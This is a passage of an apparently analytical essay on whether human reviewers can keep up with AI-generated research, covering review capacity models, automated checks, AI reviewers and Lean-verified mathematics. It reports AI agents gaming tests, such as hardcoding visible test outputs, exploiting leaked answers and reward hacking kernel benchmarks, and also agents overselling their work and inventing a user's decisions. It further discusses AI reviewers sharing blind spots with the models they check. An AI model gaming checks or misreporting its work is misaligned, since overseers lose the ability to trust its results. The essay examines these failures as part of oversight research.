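A fixed review time would still allow extremely fast growth if review capacity were unlimited. Suppose every trip around the feedback loop includes a week of review, but enough reviewers are always available. Ord shows that growth can reach infinity in finite time only if the time for one trip approaches zero, so the week of review would rule that out. But if each trip improved the software by 10%, 52 trips would make it about 140 times better in a year. Similarly, in Burtsev's model with a delay, a longer development cycle slows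 the acceleration but doesn't determine whether it happens. A company that wanted to use human understanding to prevent an explosion would therefore have to limit how many changes it adopts, as well as how soon it adopts them.

### How fast comprehension capacity grows

Nobody has measured γ. It matters more than today's review capacity, H₀, because H₀ affects the pace of research but not whether that pace rises or falls. Doubling H₀ in the first table would make progress about 1.5 times as fast at every software level. But with H₀ doubled and γ = 0, ten doublings of the software level would still take 41 years, and each would take longer than the last.

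If the software level triples in a year, comprehension capacity must grow about 2.5-fold in the same year for γ to reach the threshold of 0.83. This growth has to come from better software helping people understand more, because hiring is counted separately. AI-written explanations and automated checks are the most likely ways to achieve it.

Existing data on code review are too ambiguous to give even a rough value for γ. At the company with the doubling target, the number of changes on which each reviewer left written comments rose by only about a tenth. If AI software tripled in efficiency over roughly the same period, γ would be about 0.1. But the changes also grew longer, so the number of lines in them nearly doubled for each reviewer. Counting lines gives a γ of about 0.6, though neither figure measures understanding. For language models, with an r of 1.9, the first figure is far below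 the threshold and the second is just above it.

A company could measure γ more directly by having comparable groups of researchers learn the same varied set of past research changes, each group using a successive generation of AI tools. It would then test each researcher without the tools and record how many hours of learning they needed to pass. If the software level rose tenfold between two generations and the hours per change fell by half, γ would be about 0.3. The company would also have to repeat the test with new research, because a tool that explains last year's ideas well might do worse with ideas that AI systems have just invented.

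The value of γ could also change over time. AI tools might explain the first few generations of AI-made research so well that people keep up completely, then stop helping once the ideas become too unfamiliar. Suppose γ is 1 for the first five doublings and 0 after that, with λ and β as in the first table. The first five doublings take about three years and the next five take almost seven. The company's rate of progress during the first three years would not show that a slowdown was coming. The first sign would be that reviewers began to take longer to understand each new change.

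## Automated checks and AI explanations as substitutes for a human reader

If a company's reviewers can't keep up, it can rely on tests, have a second AI system review the first one's code, ask for explanations that people can absorb faster, or adopt changes and correct them later if the results disappoint. Good explanations raise comprehension capacity, because a person still understands the change. The other methods can let the company accept work that nobody understands, which in the growth model would remove the limit on research.

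| Substitute | What it works from | What a good result establishes | How it fails | Effect on the human reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test suite | Output on chosen inputs | The program works in those cases | Nobody tested the case that matters | Replaces the reader if a pass is enough to merge |
| AI reviewer | The change and the code around it | A model found no fault | It misses the same faults as the model that wrote the code | Helps or replaces the reader, depending on who decides |
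| AI explanation | Code, logs and results | Nothing by itself | It overstates or leaves things out | Helps the reader understand more changes |
| Later results | Scores and behavior of later models | The changes worked as measured | Nobody investigates a welcome error | Replaces the reader until something goes wrong |

### Test suites

A test suite runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the output with what the author expected. Passing shows that the program works on those inputs. Whether it works on others is a guess, and that guess is less reliable when an agent can see the tests and revise its code until they pass.

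*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured the risk of relying on tests that coding agents can see. It gave agents 30 programming tasks, ranging from a small text parser to the core of an operating system. The agents could see a written specification and tests of each feature separately. Hidden tests then checked whether the same features worked in combination, as the specification required. For a database, a hidden test might join two tables, group the result and filter it, all in one query.

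Nearly every agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but many programs failed the hidden ones. The largest gap between the two pass rates was 21 percentage points for programs whose reference version had fewer than 10,000 lines, and 100 points for those whose reference version had more than 25,000. The gap at the 90th percentile, which only the worst tenth of runs exceeded, grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in length. However, length explained only about a fifth of the variation.

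Few of these failures were deliberate. In one database, the code for each feature shared no information with the code for the others, so the program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. The worst case was supposed to be a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, but the agent had stored the expected outputs of the visible tests in a 2,900-line table. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search procedure dropped it for the version that scored higher on the visible tests. Anyone who opened the file containing the table would have seen that it didn't compile anything.

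Writing more tests helps only sometimes. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap for one database fell from 35 points to 9, but the gap for the C compiler task rose by 25 points. Even a large and respected test suite can omit a whole category of cases. Under human supervision, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 186,000-line C compiler that passed a standard suite of more than 900 programs. On the hidden tests, the compiler handled almost all valid programs correctly but accepted many invalid ones it should have rejected. The standard suite contained only valid programs, so the agent could pass it without making the compiler reject invalid ones.

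Scores can be similarly misleading in work closer to AI research. In an earlier study that Zhao and colleagues include with *SpecBench*, agents tried to speed up GPU kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's calculations on its chips. In 73.8% of cases, the kernel ran faster on its own but didn't speed up the training of a full model. The study counts all of these cases as reward hacking. That is a broad use of the term, because a kernel with a real improvement may take up so little of the training time that the overall gain is too small to notice, as Amdahl's law predicts. Either way, the score misleads a company choosing which changes to adopt. The gap between apparent and real success also widened with more revision, from 26% of tasks after ten rounds to 58% after a hundred.

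A person who watches only the score can make this worse. In *Chasing the Public Score* (2026), users repeatedly pressed agents to raise their score on an evaluation file that also contained the right answers. On a simple classification task, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 began exploiting those answers within ten rounds.

### AI reviewers

At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer checks every code change for bugs, security flaws and other defects before it can be merged. Anthropic looked back at past changes and found that this reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, its chat service. Engineers whom the company describes as among the best in the world at building such systems had missed those bugs.

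The result is good evidence that AI review adds something to human review, but much weaker evidence on whether it could replace it. For example, if 100 bugs enter the code and human readers catch 70, an AI reviewer that catches a third of the other 30 lets 20 through. If the AI reviewer working alone would also miss 25 of the 70 bugs that people catch, replacing the people would let 45 through. Anthropic's figure corresponds to the third of human-missed bugs that the AI catches. A company that wanted to remove its human readers would need to know how many of the bugs they catch the AI would miss.

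Research changes are also harder to review than most product code. In the forty-line change that penalized a model for mentioning shortcuts, the code worked as written, but the experiment was flawed. An AI reviewer could point this out, perhaps more reliably than a tired engineer, but only if the company gives it the experiment's purpose and the evidence as well as the code.

Some companies are already moving human readers out of the process. Bodkin and colleagues describe a scale of AI adoption created by Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code. Cherny places Anthropic on the third step, where automated reviewers check the work and people intervene only in exceptional cases. On the fourth, AI starts most of the agents and people "steer by intent". Bodkin and colleagues object that neither step includes a check that people understand the work.

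A company can use the same AI reviewer and still require human comprehension. The AI first removes small errors and marks the decisions that matter, and a person then spends the available hour on those decisions. The review tools at the firms in the Harvard study had not noticeably sped up human reading, but such tools mainly look for defects. A tool built to teach the reader how a change works might do better.

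### When similar models write and review

An OpenAI researcher who posts as roon, quoted by Bodkin and colleagues, wrote that staff now have "no choice but to ask another astra" to read what the first one produced. Astra is OpenAI's most capable line of models. Roon said people were still reading the code one or one and a half generations earlier.

A second copy of a model is a weaker check than a second person. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that AI agents may share weights (the internal numbers set during training), training data and training methods. They can therefore make the same mistakes more often than separate people do.

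Suppose, to use invented rates, that an AI reviewer misses 20% of bugs. If reviewers' misses were independent, two reviewers would both miss only 4%, and three would all miss less than 1%. Now suppose that half of the missed bugs are ones that every copy of the model misses. Three copies would then miss just over 10%, and a thousand copies would still miss 10%. Adding a person who finds only half of the bugs, but is just as likely to find the ones the model always misses, would cut that to 5%, so even a mediocre human reader can help more than any number of extra copies.

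A model from another company could provide some of the same independence at machine speed. But models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so they may share blind spots. A company could estimate the overlap by planting known bugs in finished research and counting those that every model misses. Unlike a person, an AI reviewer could work through hundreds of planted bugs quickly. The estimate would cover only the kinds of bug people think of planting.

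Human readers may not remain an independent check either. Companies train models partly on human approval, so the models learn to avoid mistakes that people notice. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the remaining mistakes will mostly be those that people are least likely to catch. They also expect errors unlike those humans make. In their example, an agent gives a file a name that reveals the purpose of a test to the model being tested.

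Asking a model to criticize its own work gives mixed results. In the kernel study, the share of misleading gains fell from 78.5% to 59.1% when agents stopped after each jump in the score to consider whether they were exploiting the benchmark. On a second benchmark, of scheduling and packing problems, the share rose from 44.1% to 64.8% under the same procedure. That benchmark had only ten problems, so the size of the rise is uncertain, but the result gives no reason to expect self-criticism to work everywhere.

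Shared blind spots also affect conclusions drawn from many studies. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers by AI agents, each giving evidence that the next model is not secretly pursuing goals of its own. If all ten rely on the same mistaken theory of how models behave, together they provide little more evidence than one paper. A person who reads each paper separately could find all of them sound and still miss the shared assumption. This is a reason to require understanding of how the results fit together as well as of each result.

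### AI-written explanations

An AI explanation is meant to help a human reader understand a change faster, not to replace the reader. The agent that made the change can describe what it did and why, point to the risky parts and answer questions. In the example of 500 reviewers who need five hours for each change, an accurate explanation might cut the reading to two hours, plus one hour to check the explanation against the code. The same reviewers could then understand about 3,300 changes a week instead of 2,000.

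The hour of checking is necessary because agents often describe their own work too favorably. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, the AI research group Transluce had Claude Opus 5 read about 8,600 real coding sessions. Transluce counted a session as overselling if the agent's messages would lead a reasonable user to think the work was better, more complete or more thoroughly checked than the evidence in the session supported. It found overselling in 34.7% of sessions in the public dataset SWE-chat and 5.7% of its own staff's sessions, with severe cases in 1.8% and 0.1%, respectively.

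The two datasets differ in their users, tasks and models, so neither figure is a general rate. Many of the cases were also minor. In one, an agent listed a new menu link as "verified working" although the page was behind a sign-in that the agent could not pass. The user could check the link by glancing at the screen. In a severe case, the tool for asking the user questions was broken and returned sixteen empty replies. The agent invented a choice for each one, saved the choices as the user's decisions and presented a summary of them. A later agent or a colleague reading the file would have had no reason to doubt that the user had made those choices.

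A reviewer who reads summaries of twenty changes a week, one for each, would see about one misleading summary a week at the lower rate and about seven at the higher rate. Research summaries could be worse, because nobody can check them at a glance. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Ryan Greenblatt reports that agents frequently oversell their work, but cautions that his use is unusual because he often gives them very difficult tasks whose results are hard to check. That makes his experience a poor guide to ordinary programming, but AI research contains many such tasks.

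Companies could make explanations easier to trust by requiring every factual claim in a summary to link to the output that supports it. A simple program could confirm that the link exists and the numbers match. For example, in a session that Transluce used to illustrate accurate reporting, the agent wrote that 256 tests had passed, and the output from the tests gave the same number. This check would expose invented results, but it would do less to catch omissions, because someone would have to read the whole session to establish that the agent left something out. Transluce also found omissions harder to detect.

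Bodkin says that a good description of what the code actually does may be better for people to read than the original specification. But if the agent that wrote the code also wrote the description, the description only helps people navigate the code and isn't independent evidence that the code is right.

Explanations could also cover whole fields of work. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that an agent periodically replace a large body of research with a few new studies designed to carry the same information. They would score these studies by how well a second agent, given only the new studies, can predict the original conclusions. People would have much less to read, but the score measures what a model can learn from the studies, and a person might learn less. Even if the new studies matched the original work accurately, they would repeat any errors in it.

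The direct test of an explanation is whether people who have read it can explain the change without AI help. Shen and Tamkin's experiment is somewhat encouraging, because programmers who asked their assistant for explanations learned more than those who handed over the work. Still, a single improvement in explanations would only postpone the slowdown. At the γ threshold of 0.83, unless each change also became more valuable, the time needed to understand a change would have to fall by 44% with every doubling of the software level. It would have to drop from five hours to 17 minutes after five doublings and to under a minute after ten.

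### Correcting mistakes from later results

A company can run the code instead of reading it, and fix whatever goes wrong. Much of engineering works this way. Bodkin argues against relying on this approach, starting from the AI researcher Jan Leike's distinction between crisp tasks, which have clear criteria for success, and fuzzy tasks, where experts may disagree about whether the work is good.

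Bowkis and colleagues list writing code for an experiment as a crisp task. Bodkin disagrees, because checking whether the code matches the researcher's intention takes judgment. Programming competitions have automatic checkers, but a researcher who asks for a fair comparison of two training methods may discover only during coding that unusual data or rounding errors matter. Bowkis and colleagues partly agree, writing that seemingly crisp tasks contain many judgment calls about details. A formal proof checker avoids the problem only for claims that can be stated in a formal language, and most AI research is empirical.

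If no program can check the code completely, repeated correction removes only the errors that affect what people measure. An example with invented numbers illustrates how this could happen with the scoring bug that Bodkin describes in research on weak supervisors.

The weak supervisor answers 60% of 1,000 test questions correctly, and the strong model would answer 80% if trained on correct answers. Method A brings the strong model to 66%, which recovers 30% of the gap between those two scores. Method B brings it to 70% and recovers 50%. But the scoring code leaves out any answer in the wrong format instead of marking it wrong, and Method A produces 100 such answers. The code divides 660 correct answers by 900 and reports 73.3%. Method A then appears to recover 67% of the gap, so the team adopts it instead of Method B, which is better.

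All the tests can pass despite the bug. The data loads, every readable answer gets a score, perfect answers score 100%, and readable but wrong answers score 0%. The result looks plausible and is what the team hoped for. More rounds of research could make the error larger, because agents searching for higher scores will favor methods that produce badly formatted answers to hard questions, even if no agent intends this. A reader who asked what happens to answers in the wrong format would find the bug in minutes.

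Bodkin expects errors to survive most often when they produce results that researchers want. Suppose that bugs make five results look too good and five look too bad, and that researchers recheck four in five disappointing results but only one in five pleasing ones. Four of the inflated results would survive, compared with one of the others. Bodkin adds that the pattern reverses for ideas that are out of favor. Researchers expect such ideas to fail, so they can miss a bug that caused the failure.

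Later work does correct some of these errors. Anthropic learned the limits of its agents' result on weak supervision by testing it on production-scale models, and no one had to find a fault in the experiments first.

Correction works less well when a company adopts many changes together. If fifty changes each appear to give a 1% gain and ten of the gains are false, the new model will be about 49% better instead of 64%. The team may attribute the shortfall to overlapping gains, and it has no quick way to identify the ten false ones. The company would still have a much better model, so it might reasonably decide that finding the false gains isn't worth the delay.

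That choice is harder to defend in safety research. Bowkis and colleagues accept that in most fields later experiments and real-world experience expose mistakes missed at first. But a company cannot safely deploy a powerful model just to see whether it causes serious harm. It has to rely on indirect measures such as honesty tests, and an overly favorable assessment could lead to deployment before anyone finds the error. Bodkin applies the same argument to safety tasks with a clear score. In the scoring example, the company might conclude that it could supervise its next model and proceed.

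### Whether better models close the gap

One reply is that all these checks are improving. In *SpecBench*, stronger models had smaller gaps between their results on visible and hidden tests. Bodkin acknowledges that cheating on a given benchmark generally falls as models advance. On impossible problems, for instance, Claude Mythos Preview cheated 37.5% of the time without special instructions, compared with 45% for earlier Opus models.

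Better test environments also reduce cheating. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks that had both an honest solution and a tempting shortcut. Simple changes to the environment, such as limiting which files an agent could open, cut the cheating rate by 5.7 percentage points, a relative reduction of 87.7%, without lowering the success rate. These figures imply that the cheating rate fell from about 6.5% to 0.8%.

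The trend has exceptions. Thaman found that models trained with more reinforcement learning can cheat more. One DeepSeek model trained that way exploited shortcuts in 13.9% of runs, compared with 0.6% for another model built on the same base. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* describes a later case. METR tried to estimate how long a software task this OpenAI model could complete, measured in human working time. The estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR treated the cheating, and METR regards neither figure as reliable. Such a score would have given a company very little basis for choosing models or methods.

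Bodkin answers that companies give better models harder work. Thaman found that models that almost never cheated on standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. METR's Frontier Risk Report, which Bodkin cites, looked at tasks that would take a person more than eight hours and judged at least 16% of the successful runs illegitimate. Bodkin also quotes Greenblatt's impression that AI systems are improving faster at making work look good than at doing it well.

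A rough calculation shows how much models would have to improve to offset the growth in program length. Anthropic reports that the length of task AI systems can reliably complete has been doubling about every four months, which is eightfold in a year. If program length grew at the same rate, the *SpecBench* slope implies that the gap at the 90th percentile would widen by about 24 percentage points a year for a model of fixed ability. New models would have to narrow the gap on programs of a given length by that much each year to keep the overall gap from growing. Programs probably grow more slowly than the time a person would need to write them, and length predicts the gap poorly, so the true figure could be much lower. The calculation mainly shows why falling rates on an old benchmark are weak evidence about current work.

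Bodkin puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to rely on automated checks. He considers checking code against its specification a promising problem to work on, because AI systems are good at code, tests settle some questions and people can spot-check the rest. His standard is reasonable for safety research, where a mistake could do great harm, but it may be too strict for other research. Human reviewers also miss many defects, and no company has had to prove that its human reviewers were reliable. A fair comparison would give the same faulty research to people, to AI reviewers and to both together.

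### Where automated checks are good enough

Automated checks work best on the research that most improves AI capabilities. Bowkis and colleagues note that such research generally targets properties that are easy to measure, so a team can train a model, test it and try again. If a new training method reaches the same score with half the computing power, and the result holds at larger scale and on new tests, a company has good reason to use it even if nobody knows why it works.

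Parts of safety research can have measurable goals too. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) had AI agents work on ten specific kinds of misbehavior, using public benchmarks and automated auditing tools. The paper cautions that these measures are only proxies for how a model behaves in use. It also tested for side effects only in mathematics, college-level knowledge and instruction following, so the methods could have damaged other abilities unnoticed. Research without a clear measure of success may not benefit in the same way.

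A company might therefore rely on measured results instead of human understanding for most capability research and keep human readers for the rest. If this exempted four changes in five, staff who can understand 2,000 changes a week could keep up with 10,000. The company could then adopt up to five times as many improvements as it could if staff had to understand every change, but much of the safety research needed to judge the resulting models would still move only as fast as people can read it.

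## Mathematical results that were verified before they were understood

In mathematics, a computer can check whether a proof is correct before anyone understands it. AI systems solved several famous open problems in the second half of 2026, and the dates give some idea of how long experts then took to understand why the answers are right. AI research has no comparable record, and checking a result there is much harder to separate from understanding it.

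### What a proof checker guarantees

A proof checker is a program that reads a proof written in a formal language and confirms that every step follows from earlier ones. Anthropic, OpenAI and the company Axiom Math all use one called Lean. An author, who may be an AI agent, writes a file containing definitions, a statement and a proof. If Lean accepts the file, the statement follows from the definitions, barring a bug in Lean. Unlike a test suite, a proof covers every case in the statement.

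The guarantee applies only to the statement in the file, so a person still has to confirm that this statement matches what the author meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide from a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A short Lean version looks right but is false, because it allows zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would reject any proof of it. A misstatement that is true but easier to prove than the intended theorem is more dangerous, because Lean would accept a proof of it.

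Reading the statement usually takes far less time than reading the proof. Axiom's proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of symmetry, has 43.1 million lines. At 200 lines an hour, the careful reading speed for ordinary code, one person would need more than 100 working years to read it. The definitions the statement relies on take up about 5,600 lines, which would take 28 hours to read at the same speed, though advanced mathematics is surely slower to read. Even so, by November 12 Xena's author had met nobody who had carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases in the list.

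Skipping this step can mislead people about what a machine has checked. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and 290 of their theorems came with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for about 38 of the 290 doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered more, but a reader who saw only that the paper "came with Lean code" could easily have assumed that the proof of the conjecture had been checked.

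Even a person who checks a proof may not understand it. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow recalls spending many hours as a graduate student checking every step of a handwritten proof. When his advisor asked for the intuition behind it, he "had nothing". He understood the result only years later, after he and a colleague wrote a different proof.

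### Four results and their dates

| Result | Found | Checked by computer | Explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian counterexample | Announced July 20, 2026 | The same day | Mostly, by July 21 |
| Faster algorithms for 3SUM and shortest paths | By October 5 | By October 5 | In the first paper, with a simpler proof the same month |
| Refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis | October 16 | By October 26, with a remaining gap closed by November 6 | Simpler proofs by October 28 and an elementary one by November 28 |
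| Classification of finite simple groups | By about 100 mathematicians over decades | In 24 days, released October 26 | In outline, long before the computer check |

The Jacobian conjecture was, roughly, that if a map built from polynomials can be undone near every point, it can be undone everywhere. The AI model Claude Fable helped find a counterexample in three dimensions. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, checked it with the proof checker Isabelle on the day it was announced. Checks in Lean, another proof checker, appeared the same day. A mathematician can also check the counterexample by hand. One calculation shows that the map can be undone near every point, and another shows that it sends three different points to the same one, so the starting point can't be determined from the output.

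These calculations don't show where the map comes from. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), posted on his blog What's new one day after the announcement, the mathematician Terence Tao writes that the map looks at first like "a massive miracle", because about 1,300 coefficients all have to cancel. He then explains it geometrically. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, any of which could have been the linear polynomial, so three different inputs give the same output. But if the linear polynomial shares no root with the quadratic, you can still tell which factor was which after a small change to the cubic, so the multiplication can be undone locally.

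Tao can confirm by calculation that the inputs form an ordinary three-dimensional space, as the construction requires, but he has no fully satisfactory geometric reason why they do. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen wanted a different kind of explanation. *Jacobian Conjecture*, their paper, explains which combinations of variables appear in the formula but calls the choice of coefficients an open problem, although Tao's construction produces those coefficients. A company that required understanding would have to decide whether Tao's account was enough. His account would probably satisfy a rule requiring an explanation of how a change works, since it shows how to build the example from simpler parts.

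3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The standard method takes time proportional to n² for n numbers, and many computer scientists had assumed nobody could lower the exponent. Claude found an algorithm that lowers it to 1.9992, and the same idea lowers the exponent for finding the shortest path between every pair of points in a network from 3 to 2.9995. In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) then worked to understand, simplify and strengthen the algorithm. Claude also checked the main results in the proof assistant Lean.

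The central idea is short. A 1982 method for multiplying matrices computes every entry of the answer, and the new algorithm leaves out the operations that contribute only to entries that aren't needed. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had already tried similar approaches with other algebraic identities, without success, so when they read the solution they knew the problem well and had partly explored the route it took. *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026) followed within the month.

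The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding a setting of n on-off switches that satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three switches. Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ steps, and the hypothesis was that no algorithm could do fundamentally better. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes it with an algorithm that a Claude model found on October 16 without human input. OpenAI's model found one the same day. According to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), OpenAI's first version was "completely unreadable", and a team spent ten days rewriting it.

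Outside experts produced simpler proofs within two days of the companies publishing their papers on October 26. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), Fortnow points readers to one by Ryan O'Donnell and mentions another by Shiva Kintali. Both proofs use a somewhat slower algorithm to simplify the argument. By November 21, a blogger with a physics doctorate had outlined the argument for general readers in *The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis* (2026). A week later, *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reported an even simpler refutation.

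Understanding the original papers takes longer. Anthropic's paper has the label "Human understanding: some parts" on the preprint site Hexagon. Three leading specialists, two of whom proposed the hypothesis in 1999, began examining the result in October and had not published a report by November 28. Most people who say they understand the refutation probably understand one of the simpler versions. Understanding a simpler version would be enough for many purposes. An AI company could similarly have its staff simplify a change and then adopt the simpler version, even if it works slightly less well.

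People also had to compare the Lean files with the papers. OpenAI's Lean proof covers a slightly slower algorithm than its paper describes, though the slower one still refutes the hypothesis. Both companies' Lean proofs count steps on a theoretical machine, while the papers describe an ordinary computer. According to Novaknown, Carlos Toledo, an independent researcher who works with Claude, pointed out this difference on the day of release and reported a machine-checked link between the two models eleven days later. Some of the steps around that link are still in ordinary prose.

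People wrote and accepted the proof of the classification of finite simple groups long before a computer checked it, which reverses the usual order. The original proof runs to roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how staff directed dozens of AI agents that translated it into Lean in 24 days. The work exposed 34 noteworthy problems in the published record and many small errors. In the most serious case, the accepted proof of a key step was wrong, although the step is true, as Cook explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (2026). Cureton, Ilin and colleagues used another route around it in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

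The computer check made the theorem far more certain but did little to help anyone understand it. A student would still start with something like the 350-page overview that Scientific American called the short version in 2015. No one can hold 43.1 million lines in mind, and the best-known human proof was already too long for most mathematicians to read in full. The errors are also evidence against treating human understanding as a substitute for verification, because experts understood the overall argument well enough to be right about the theorem, yet the published details still contained mistakes.

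### Many experts and few results

The three AI discoveries suggest that experts can grasp the main idea of a short, correct AI result within days. If research changes were similar, requiring comprehension would delay each one by days or weeks, though agents could use some of that time to work ahead. But these results received far more attention than an ordinary research change would. Within five weeks of the 3-SAT announcements, the refutation had attracted at least three simpler proofs, a panel of specialists, and several volunteers who checked the Lean files. A company could not assign that many people to each of 2,000 changes a week.

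The 722 papers in OpenAI's October release address 372 open problems, and Fortnow wrote in *Open No More* (2026) that they would "take a while to process". Five weeks later, according to Xena, nobody had systematically confirmed that the Lean statements matched the papers, a much smaller task than understanding the proofs. OpenAI had also retracted three papers that had no Lean code because of a sign error.

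Suppose a field has 40 specialists who work in pairs, and each pair needs two weeks to understand a result. The field can then understand ten results a week, so 372 results would take about 37 weeks, even though each takes only two weeks once a pair starts on it. If an AI company released another 372 every six months, the specialists would fall further behind each time. The famous cases show how long experts took to understand one result when they put other work aside, but they provide very little evidence of how many results those experts could understand in a year.

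The readers also had help from AI. Tao used a chatbot to discuss the problem and confirm calculations, and Fortnow recommends asking AI when a reader gets stuck in a proof. This is mildly encouraging for comprehension elasticity, but nobody timed similar readers without AI, and some of these readers were among the best in the world at this work.

Fortnow normally assumes that a new proof is wrong until it convinces him otherwise, but a reader who trusts the computer check can skip that stage and look for the reason the result is true. AI researchers usually lack this advantage because most of their claims are about what happens when a company trains a model on particular data, which no checker can derive from definitions. A reviewer might spend a week working out why a data filter improves a model and then learn that the improvement came from a faulty comparison. Because the reviewer has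 to verify and understand the claim at the same time, the lag is probably shorter in mathematics than for an equally difficult change in AI research.

### Research changes that a proof could cover

Some research changes do resemble theorems. For example, a company may want to replace slow low-level code with a faster version, and the specification is that both versions give the same output for every valid input. An agent could write thousands of lines of intricate code and a proof that it meets the specification. A reviewer would then need to understand only the specification and what counts as a valid input. Proofs could also cover code that loads training data, which should deliver each example exactly once, and code that adds up results from many chips, which should include every result.

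Even here, the specification has to account for rounding error. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Requiring identical outputs would therefore rule out many useful improvements, and a looser rule would have to state how large a difference is acceptable. It may be feasible to prove a limit on the rounding error of one calculation, but whether errors of that size affect a model after months of training is an empirical question.

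Speed is often easier to measure than to prove. In *Complexity and Lean* (2026), Fortnow describes a simple calculation that obviously runs in a reasonable time, though proving this formally is very complicated. A company can avoid the problem by proving only that new code gives the right answer and timing it on its own chips. OpenAI's release included a method, checked in Lean, for multiplying n-by-n matrices in about n^2.25 steps. AI models spend most of their computing on matrix multiplication, but such a theorem describes how the number of steps grows for very large matrices, and the method could still be slower at the sizes companies use.

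A proof could also prevent some errors in experiments. Scoring code that quietly leaves out badly formatted answers would fail a specification that defines the score as the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions. A person can understand that specification in seconds. For the grader that penalized a model for mentioning shortcuts, a proof could establish that the code subtracts the right number of points, but not that the model becomes more honest, which was the claim that needed checking.

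The saving depends on how many changes have specifications that are much shorter than the code. Suppose that, in the example of 500 reviewers who need five hours per change, 30% of changes come with a proof and a specification that takes half an hour to read. The average review time falls to 3.65 hours, and capacity rises from 2,000 changes a week to about 2,740. Even if reading the specifications took no time, capacity could not exceed about 2,860, because the other 70% of changes would still take five hours each.

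## Competition and the pressure to skip review

Most research changes have no short specification that a proof could cover, so a company that wants to understand them has to spend staff time on it. A company with close rivals has a strong reason to spend less time on this, even if its managers believe in requiring human understanding.

### What the leading companies require now

Bodkin and colleagues found no leading AI company that has published a rule requiring staff to show they understand the work before development continues. The companies' public statements are about approval and automated checks. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, said in a 2026 keynote that AI generates 75% of the company's new code and that engineers approve it. Under Google's review guide, reviewers should also understand the code they are responsible for, but Pichai's statement doesn't show how closely engineers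 follow the guide when reviewing that much code.

Anthropic requires an automated Claude review of every change, and at least one of its teams is deliberately reducing human review. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang et al., 2026) explains that once automated reviews were thorough and covered most changes, the team began looking for the least human review time that wouldn't increase incidents or reverted changes. People still approve changes according to risk (InfoQ, *Anthropic Outlines its AI-Powered Code Review Process for Claude Code*, 2026). The team's principle, "You land it, you own it", makes an engineer responsible for a change without necessarily requiring them to understand it.

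InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude writes about 90% of the Claude Code team's code, and that the team says nobody keeps a complete mental model of it. One pull request went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. That may have improved the code, but it happened while people were asleep and could not follow it. The team builds a product, so it may work differently from the researchers who train Anthropic's models.

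Boris Cherny's scale of AI adoption, posted in July 2026, suggests the same thing. He placed Anthropic on the third step, where people manage only the exceptions, but added that it was "pushing toward 4", where hundreds or thousands of agents run at once. His post describes how companies adopt AI, though, and isn't company policy.

By Anthropic's measurements, Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026. A person still approved the results of that work, but could do so without knowing how they worked. Claude was at least a collaborator on more than 90% of all the work, but was fully autonomous in none of it. Anthropic also relied on Claude for these measurements. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July records, Claude investigated how staff carried them out, and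 a separate Claude model rated the degree of automation.

People later read very little of what the agents do. Of the roughly 100,000 transcripts that Anthropic's monitors flag each week, about 50 reach a human reviewer. These reviewers look for dangerous behavior rather than trying to understand research, but the ratio is a rough indication of how scarce human attention has become.

Individual researchers describe losing track of their work. Daniel Selsam, whose remarks on researchers losing ownership of their work were discussed earlier, was an early developer of Lean and has worked at OpenAI for almost five years. In his *Personal Statement on AI Risk* (2026), he also warns against overstating how much AI speeds up research today and lists work that remains slow, such as interpreting ambiguous experiments, so he isn't simply exaggerating what AI can do. An Anthropic employee described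 days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

These accounts come from a few people, and worried people are more likely to write them. They are consistent with the official statements, because an engineer at any of these companies could approve every change, as the company requires, and read almost none of the code. To meet a comprehension requirement, companies would therefore have to reverse a trend toward reading less of the code on at least some of their teams.

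### How quickly a slower leader loses its lead

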